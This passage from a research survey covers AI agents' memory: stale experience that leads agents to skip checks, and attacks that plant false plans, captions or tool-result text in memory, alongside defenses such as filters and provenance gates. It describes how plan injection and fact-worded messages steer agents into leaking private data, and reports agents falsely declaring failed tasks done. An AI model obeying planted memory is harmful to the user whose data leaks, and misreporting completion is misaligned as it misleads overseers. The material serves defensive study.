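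The agent gained its experience by completing an earlier task itself, using either the same version of the service as in the final task or the other version. In a third condition, it did no earlier task. The experiment tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. When the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, the models succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience.

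Agents with outdated experience still often failed when they could always find complete documentation with one search. They succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with no experience succeeded in 88% to 100%. The 49% was for cases where the tool definition given to the agent already listed the new field or value.

Experience seems to make agents stop checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before making a change. With experience, at most 6% of runs included such a search, whether the experience was valid or not. One model wrote, "I already know the format from the previous search". In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation and outdated experience, the agent ended by reporting that the task was done.

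Agents did worse the more experience they had with the old version. They completed 46% of final tasks after one earlier task on that version, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. With valid experience, success stayed between 97% and 100%.

Xu and colleagues also compared four ways of storing the experience. The earlier task either stayed in the conversation, or the agent wrote a memory file that appeared in its system prompt in a new session. With retrieved memory, the agent received only the three entries from its notes that best matched the request. With a skill, it received its notes and a reusable Python script it had written.

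| Storage | Valid experience | Outdated experience | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 27 |
| Retrieved memory | 96% | 76% | 20 |
| Skill | 91% | 61% | 30 |

Agents without memory completed only 3% to 10% of these tasks, which referred to information from the earlier task, such as who belongs to "my review panel". Agents with outdated experience did much better. Their first command nearly always named the right people but often put them in the wrong field. Deleting the memory would have removed the correct names along with the old field name.

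Agents with notes did better than those with the earlier conversation, and they searched the documentation more often (24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2%). The researchers didn't test why. Perhaps a note is harder to copy than a complete earlier command.

### Why checking the result worked

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies for outdated experience in the conversation. This table covers the fully documented tests. The last two rows come from a separate run, in which agents with no remedy succeeded 45% of the time.

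| Remedy | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
| System prompt tells the agent to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| Agent must check the saved result | 91% | 6.5 |
| Request tells the agent to read the documentation first | 99% | 3.7 |
| Service returns the saved item after each change | 79% | 4.6 |

Agents could see from the version notice that something had changed but not what, and they still searched the documentation first in only 7% of runs. Adding the version number to a memory file worked slightly better, raising success from 72% to 77%. A date or version stamp on a memory is therefore useful mainly if something makes the agent, or the software around it, act when the stamp is out of date.

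Telling agents to read the documentation worked only when the instruction came with the request. When it was in the system prompt, agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, apparently because they thought they already knew the answer. The instruction also can't help if the documentation doesn't contain the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent given the instruction with the request searched, but only 25% succeeded.

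When told to check the result, agents still started with the old command in 84% of runs, but then looked at what the service had saved, noticed the mistake and corrected it. An agent can't know from memory the outcome of a command it has just run, so it has less reason to skip this check. Even without the instruction, some agents checked after using an old command, and 94 of those 97 runs succeeded. Of the 184 runs with an old command and no check, 183 failed.

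With incomplete documentation, telling agents to check their results raised success from 23% to 69%, but they needed 10.6 model calls per task. With valid experience they needed about three calls in both settings, so checking every result would cost two to three times as much as trusting correct memory. Developers could limit the cost by having agents check only actions with lasting effects.

Qwen3.8-Flash checked every result without being told to. In tests where the tool's definition listed the current fields, it succeeded every time with outdated experience, while the other five models' success rates ranged from 5% to 70%.

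Agents can also learn from their memory to check their results. When the researchers wrote the history of the earlier task by hand and ended it with a check of the saved result, agents copied the check and succeeded 88% of the time with outdated experience. With a handwritten history that lacked the check, they succeeded 58% of the time. Saving successful runs that end with a check might therefore be an easy safeguard, although the researchers tested these histories to show how they can bias experiments.

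The service that returns the saved item is probably the closest match for screen agents, because the next screenshot often shows what happened. Even so, in 59 of the 77 failures in that test, the agent received the wrong saved item and didn't try again. A screenshot can also look right before the program has saved anything, and *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports that screen agents often stop at this point without checking the final file or setting.

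*Don't Act Blindly* (2026) describes VeriGUI, which trains screen agents to check the effect of each action and recover from failures. The paper's robustness test assumes that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. An event saved without guests changes the screen, so the test doesn't show whether VeriGUI would catch that kind of mistake.

### Linking a lesson to its evidence

An agent can also check a memory before acting on it, if the system has kept the evidence. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. The tasks took place in text-based simulations and in apps that the agent reached through tools. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and identified the likely cause:

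| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a false item | 70 |
| It applied a sound item outside its scope | 41 |
| It misread or misused a sound item that did apply | 45 |
| It followed a sound item and overlooked a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

In 114 of the 184 failures linked to memory, the memory item involved was sound. In one, a user asked the agent to do what a friend's text message requested. The agent retrieved a lesson from memory about answering such messages and sent the friend an unnecessary confirmation, so it failed the task. Removing false lessons from memory, as VerificAgent's reviewers did, wouldn't prevent a mistake like this one.

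Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, stores each lesson with links to the full record of the run it came from and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons. It is prompted to open the linked evidence if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, or after an action fails.

To measure harm, the researchers took tasks that the agent had solved in at least two of three runs without memory, and counted how often it failed them with memory. It failed 4.5% of the time with lessons and links, and 6.5% with the same lessons alone. When they reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time. The lessons therefore made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already do, and the links made it more reliable still. With three earlier memory methods, the agent failed about as often as in the rerun, or more often.

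The average score over all tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with links. False items and items used outside their scope caused 13 failures with links and 26 without them.

Some of this gain may come from the prompt. The version without links also lacked the instruction to look for evidence, and WikiTrace did better even in runs where the agent never opened any evidence. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instruction may have made it more selective. Testing an agent with the links but without the instruction would show how much the evidence itself contributes.

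Opening the evidence helped most when the agent had run into a problem. In the text simulations, WikiTrace beat lessons alone by 10.4 points when the agent opened the evidence after a failed attempt, an unexpected obstacle or a doubt about a lesson, and by 3.7 points when it did so without such a problem. The evidence changed the agent's plan in 43% of the runs where the agent opened any. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as lessons alone, a far smaller increase than that from checking every result in Experience Rot.

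All the lessons have to fit in the prompt, so the method would need a search step to handle a large memory. A screen agent's evidence would also include screenshots, which the AGMem experiments showed can mislead it in their own way.

### Correct memory that agents don't use

Teaching agents to doubt their memory has a drawback if they already use it poorly. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested this with tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a fact changes before the agent needs it. For example, a customer might agree to one refund and later negotiate a different amount. The agent can find the fact only in memory, and without memory it completed none of these tasks.

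With GPT-4.1 mini and a similarity search, the retrieved memories included the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of those. It failed to use the correct memory in the other 45% (95% interval roughly 33% to 58%). The true figure may be a little lower, because in an audit of 100 cases the automatic measure sometimes missed values the agent had used in a different format.

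Some of these agents did use their memory, but the search often returned the old value along with the new one, with nothing to show which was current. Some agents chose the old value, and others asked the user or averaged the two. Agents that received the full history in order did much better on changed facts, but in tasks that required several facts, they still failed to use all of them in up to half of cases.

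Memory systems that replace old values avoid much of this confusion. Across three models, success on changed facts ranged from 30% to 95% with similarity search, from 70% to 100% with a store that overwrites each fact, and from 80% to 100% with a summary that a language model rewrites after every session. In the first round of tests, the search and the overwriting store together did worse than the store alone, because the search brought the old values back.

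Mishra and Mishra also added faulty records to the customer-support tasks. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small, statistically insignificant effects. Stale records did more harm, but the loss was significant only for the combined system, which dropped 25 points when 30% of records were stale. The tests were too small to rule out moderate harm from contradictory or irrelevant records. Irrelevant statements also had little effect on phone agents in OS-SPEAR.

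Newer models don't necessarily use their memory more readily. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all the customer-support tasks with changed facts when it had the full history, but only 75% with a similarity search. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75% even with the full history. Opus often quoted the correct refund and then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had told it. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but a company might prefer an agent that asks before paying a refund.

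## Memory altered by an attacker (plan injection and false visual memories)

Outdated paths and false lessons arise by accident, but an attacker who can write to an agent's memory chooses what false information to store and can try to choose which future task will make the agent retrieve it.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Developers often defend against this by marking all outside content as data and telling the model not to obey it. That doesn't work for a stored plan, because the agent has to follow its plan. If an attacker alters the plan, the false steps appear where the agent normally finds its own decisions.

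In a direct attack, the attacker changes the file or database that holds the memory. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Context manipulation attacks* that many agents keep their memory on the user's device or with an outside service, where it may be poorly protected. In an indirect attack, the agent reads hostile content during an ordinary task and saves it. Some of the same researchers had earlier used this method on ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents, and redirected cryptocurrency payments in other users' later sessions.

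### Hostile screens and intact memory

An early study of phone agents suggested that memory could protect against some attacks. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, put hostile content on phone screens and tested an agent called MobileAgent with and without long-term memory. The memory held tutorials and user habits, and the attacks didn't change it. With memory, the success rate of attempts to steal private information fell from 65.1% to 14.0% for attacks through an app and from 59.4% to 8.0% for attacks through websites.

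However, memory made the agent more vulnerable in four of six comparisons of attacks meant to steer its choices or stop it from working. When the hostile content was in system data, such as a wallpaper, memory raised the success rate of attacks that steer choices from 20.0% to 55.1%. The researchers found that the agent with memory noticed more of the hostile content and was more willing to follow it. They think it still resisted theft because a request for private data had little to do with the user's task. Relevance to the task also mattered a great deal when Patlan and colleagues attacked the memory itself.

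### Plan injection on two web agents

Patlan and colleagues tested two agents that operate a web browser. Browser-use chooses one action at a time, based on the user's goal and a memory of its earlier steps. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into subtasks and a separate navigation agent that carries them out. After each step, the planner checks progress against the plan and adjusts it if necessary. GPT-4o made the decisions in Browser-use and the plans in Agent-E.

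The simulated attacker could add text only to the stored context, meaning Browser-use's memory or Agent-E's plan. The user's request, the web pages, the system prompt and the agent's code stayed the same. Patlan and colleagues call the attack on the plan "plan injection" and describe their attacker as restricted. But few people can write to the plan of someone else's agent, whereas anyone can publish a hostile web page. The researchers made the changes themselves, so their results show what an altered plan does but not how easily an attacker could alter one.

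The first test used 15 requests for each of four attacker goals, and Agent-E ran each request five times. Agent-E was easiest to manipulate on matters of opinion. It gave the attacker's chosen opinion in 94.7% of runs when the added step fitted the user's task, and in 70.7% when it didn't. With factual questions, it gave the attacker's false answer in 18.7% of runs when the step fitted the task and 0% when it didn't, probably because it could find the correct answer on the web.

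When the goal was to send private data to the attacker, an injected step unrelated to the task never worked, while one that fitted the task worked 35.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 53.3% when the injected steps formed a plausible chain from the user's request to the attacker's goal. The test used only 15 requests, so that increase could partly be chance.

The second test used 45 web tasks, and in each one the attacker tried to get the user's name, address and date of birth. Without defenses, prompt injection and altered context both succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. The researchers then added a security warning to the system prompt and markers around content from the web. On Agent-E, these defenses made prompt injection succeed much less often, but a single altered plan still worked 46% of the time. Altered memory worked up to 63% of the time on Browser-use.

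Patlan and colleagues say that plan injection succeeds up to three times as often as comparable prompt injection, but elsewhere they give the same multiple for chained steps over unrelated ones. The published rates support the second comparison, since chained steps succeeded 63% of the time on Browser-use and unrelated steps 19%. The defense's markers also covered only web content, so the test partly shows the defense failing on text it wasn't applied to.

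Agent-E's separate planner helped, as added steps that fitted the task succeeded 20.6% of the time, compared with 31% on Browser-use. The planner could reject steps unrelated to the request, but it judged steps by whether they seemed plausible, and an attacker can write plausible steps. It also measured progress against the altered plan, and the navigation agent took its subtasks from the planner. Separating planning from navigation limits what a hostile page can do to the plan, but it doesn't show whether the stored plan has changed since the planner wrote it. Software could check this by comparing the stored plan with a protected copy, without judging its contents.

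Both agents ran on models that are now old. The researchers say that initial experiments with stronger reasoning models suggested lower attack success, but they didn't test this fully.

### False memories from altered images

An attacker can also corrupt memory without writing any text. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) made small changes to photos that users shared with a conversational assistant. The changes are meant to be invisible to people but make a model interpret the photo as a different image the attacker chose. The assistant stores the photo and may retrieve it many conversations later as a record of what the user showed it.

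In one version of the attack, the altered photo belongs to a conversation that also describes the event in words. This version had an average success rate of 61.6% across five memory systems. Storing the attacker's chosen image itself, which should be about as effective as the attack can get, raised the average to 67.9%. The small difference suggests that disguising the image weakened the attack only slightly.

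The researchers count an attack as successful when the answer resembles the attacker's image, but this measure seems to mostly reflect retrieval. In all five systems, the success rate equals the retrieval rate with the undisguised image and is about 89% of it with the altered photo. The assistants' answers would be unlikely to follow retrieval so exactly across such different systems. The loss of correct answers is probably a better measure of harm, and it was about 17 percentage points in every system. The assistants could still answer many questions from the text of the conversation, which limited the damage.

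In the other version, the user shares a photo on a new topic, so no earlier text contradicts it. The assistant repeated the attacker's false claim in 37.5% to 81.3% of cases, depending on the memory system. These percentages are consistent with only 16 test cases per system, so the differences between systems are uncertain.

In this attack, the attacker perturbs a photo so that a model writes a false caption for it when the assistant saves it. The caption enters memory as ordinary text, and the altered image may no longer be in view when the assistant uses it. The false caption can affect any later task that retrieves it, whereas a pop-up that covers part of the screen can harm only the current task unless the agent saves something from it.

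Bouzidi and colleagues tested assistants only in conversation, not while operating a computer. A computer-use agent that stores screenshots might have the same weakness, but the attack changes a whole photo, and an attacker would usually control only part of a screenshot, such as an advertisement. *MemVenom* (2026) studies a closer case, in which an attacker plants images and text in a memory that web agents search using screenshots.

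Text filters did little against false captions. A language model that checked each caption before storage had no effect, because the captions were fluent and plausible and the model had no accurate description to compare them with. Blurring the photo before captioning worked better and lowered average attack success from 35.9% to 15.6% in a test with GPT-4o mini. For a screen agent, blurring would also remove small text and icons, which are often the reason for keeping a screenshot.

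### How long planted content lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed an attacker's text in one tool result during the first task and followed it through later tasks. The attacker did nothing else. The agents used tools for office work, travel, banking and messaging, and didn't operate a screen. After each task, the memory system saved its own record of what had happened, and the next task began with a fresh context and whatever the system retrieved.

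The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on tasks from one area, using planted text that another model had refined for each memory system. The column for unrefined text shows how much this refinement mattered.

| Memory system | Item stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, unrefined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 7.8% |
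| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 20.4% |

Nearly every system stored the item, so the large differences between systems arose after storage. Graphiti keeps full records, but its search returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one run the researchers inspected, those facts did not include the attacker's text. A memory system can limit an attack through what it returns, even if it was not designed to defend against one.

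In the first tasks, when agents read the refined text directly, they did what the attacker wanted 4% to 26% of the time. The rate was higher in later tasks in all five systems, so a security test that stopped after the first task would have underestimated the attack.

The planted content also spread, because an agent that acted on it often saved a record of doing so, which created another copy. In 37% to 63% of the later tasks where planted content came back, at least some of it was in a newer or rewritten entry (calculated from the published shares). Deleting the original entry would leave those copies in place, much as deleting a faulty memory leaves the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it.

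In sequences of up to 60 tasks from all four areas, the share of tasks affected fell in four of the systems as the number of tasks since the first exposure grew. In Letta, it stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 tasks, probably because Letta keeps some core memory in every prompt.

The attack worked less often when the memory already held ordinary conversations. When the researchers first loaded about 50 of them, the planted item affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. But even a low rate per task adds up over a run, and with Memora the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

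### Filtering what an agent stores

The most direct defense is to inspect each entry before saving it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) first attacked assistants that handle email and calendars. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistants saved about 98% of the planted messages and acted on about 60%.

Ordinary prompt-injection detectors missed most of these messages, and one trained detector caught none. A ChatGPT model that checked for injection caught 85% of messages worded as commands but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. For example, a false statement that a colleague has a new address looks like something an assistant should remember.

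The researchers' own filter, AM-Sentry, has several levels. At the middle level, a language model scores each entry's origin, reliability, type and usefulness, and a formula uses the scores to accept or reject the entry. With most models, this level still let through at least 70% of the attacks. The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the attacker has misled the first. It let through an average of 15% of the attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B.

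AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the assistant retrieves them. Combined with the strictest filter, this screening brought average attack success below 12% with three models and to 20% with Llama. The assistants' answers were only slightly less accurate. AM-Sentry adds up to two model calls before saving an entry and another check before using it. The attackers in this test didn't know about the filter, and an attacker who knew about it could write messages that pass it.

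This kind of filter could do more harm to a computer-use agent. The retrieval screen removes memories that contain instructions unless they come from a trusted source, and a step list consists entirely of instructions. If an agent learned how to use a program from a website, it would lose that knowledge unless the developer trusted the website.

Human reviewers, like those in VerificAgent, can make finer judgments. But they would find a false address harder to catch than an openly harmful rule, because they would need to know the right address.

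### Recording origin and restricting what entries can do

A system can also record where each memory entry came from and have software restrict the entry's use accordingly. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats only what the user typed and what somebody has confirmed as trusted. Everything from web pages, files and tools starts as untrusted and stays untrusted when a model summarizes it. Otherwise, an attacker's message could become trusted simply because the agent had reworded it.

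PerMIT divides the work between two models. The protected model plans and uses tools, but it can't read untrusted memories and receives only a reference to each one. A second model can read and search the untrusted memories but has no tools. To use an untrusted value, such as an address from an old email, the protected model must send it through a confirmation gate. The gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model accepts or rejects the value.

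The researchers proved two properties of this design, and the proof checker Lean verified the core of both proofs. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something confirmed for that exact tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting state, user input and random choices but may have different untrusted memories. If D is everything displayed and decided at the gate, and B is the protected model's behavior, then

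D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

Hidden memory can affect what the agent does only by changing a value checked at the gate, so an attacker must get a bad value past whoever checks it.

The table compares PerMIT with an undefended memory that uses similarity search. The memory score is the harmonic mean of seven measures of how well the agent uses memory, so one very poor result lowers it sharply.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, PerMIT accepting everything | Attack success, PerMIT with model checking | Memory score, undefended | Memory score, PerMIT with model checking |
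|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 99 | 79 |

Kimi K2.5 provides the clearest evidence of whether a defense helps, because the attack often worked on it without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in every setup, so its results can't show any security benefit from a defense. All the attack success rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per setup. If so, a true success rate of up to 14% would still be compatible with seeing no successful attacks.

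PerMIT's effect on usefulness depended on the model. Three models scored higher with PerMIT than with the undefended memory, perhaps because its second model searches memory better, but GPT-5.4 lost 20 points. People may get tired of confirming values and start accepting everything. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure human effort, but in a simulated community of 120 users, sharing confirmations reduced the number each user had to make by 38%.

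PerMIT's guarantees apply only if nobody can alter stored entries or their labels. Plan injection, as Patlan and colleagues tested it, violates that condition, so a developer would also need to protect the storage, for example by signing each entry cryptographically. A user can also confirm a wrong value, such as an incorrect address, which the agent can then reuse with the same tool without asking.

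PerMIT would also need changes for agents that operate a screen. It can check the address passed to an email tool, but a click specifies only a position, and its effect depends on what is at that position. A computer-use agent also has to read the current screen, which is itself untrusted content. PerMIT could still keep an old web page from influencing a new task through memory, but it could not keep a hostile page that is currently open from doing so directly.

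### Leaving memory out

Developers can avoid these risks by giving an agent no memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that operates a remote browser, runs code and reads connected apps such as Google Drive. OpenAI launched the agent in July 2025 with memory disabled, and AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, citing the system card, lists this among the agent's safety measures. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI disabled memory because testers had shown attacks that leaked data a little at a time. OpenAI therefore seems to have been more concerned about private data leaving memory than about false records entering it.

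Researchers at the security company Radware found a related flaw in ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, that let an attacker use memory and connected apps to gain lasting access, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI fixed it in December 2025.

That month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described new defenses for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI had trained a model to invent attacks and then trained the agent to resist them. The company still thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and it advises users to stay logged out of websites when a task allows it. The post covers hostile content that the agent reads during a task and doesn't discuss memory.

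OpenAI has since become more willing to let agents keep notes, as in Codex. Checking a note against the original messages would help an agent catch its own errors. It wouldn't help if the agent had accurately copied a false claim from a hostile page, because the note would match the original.
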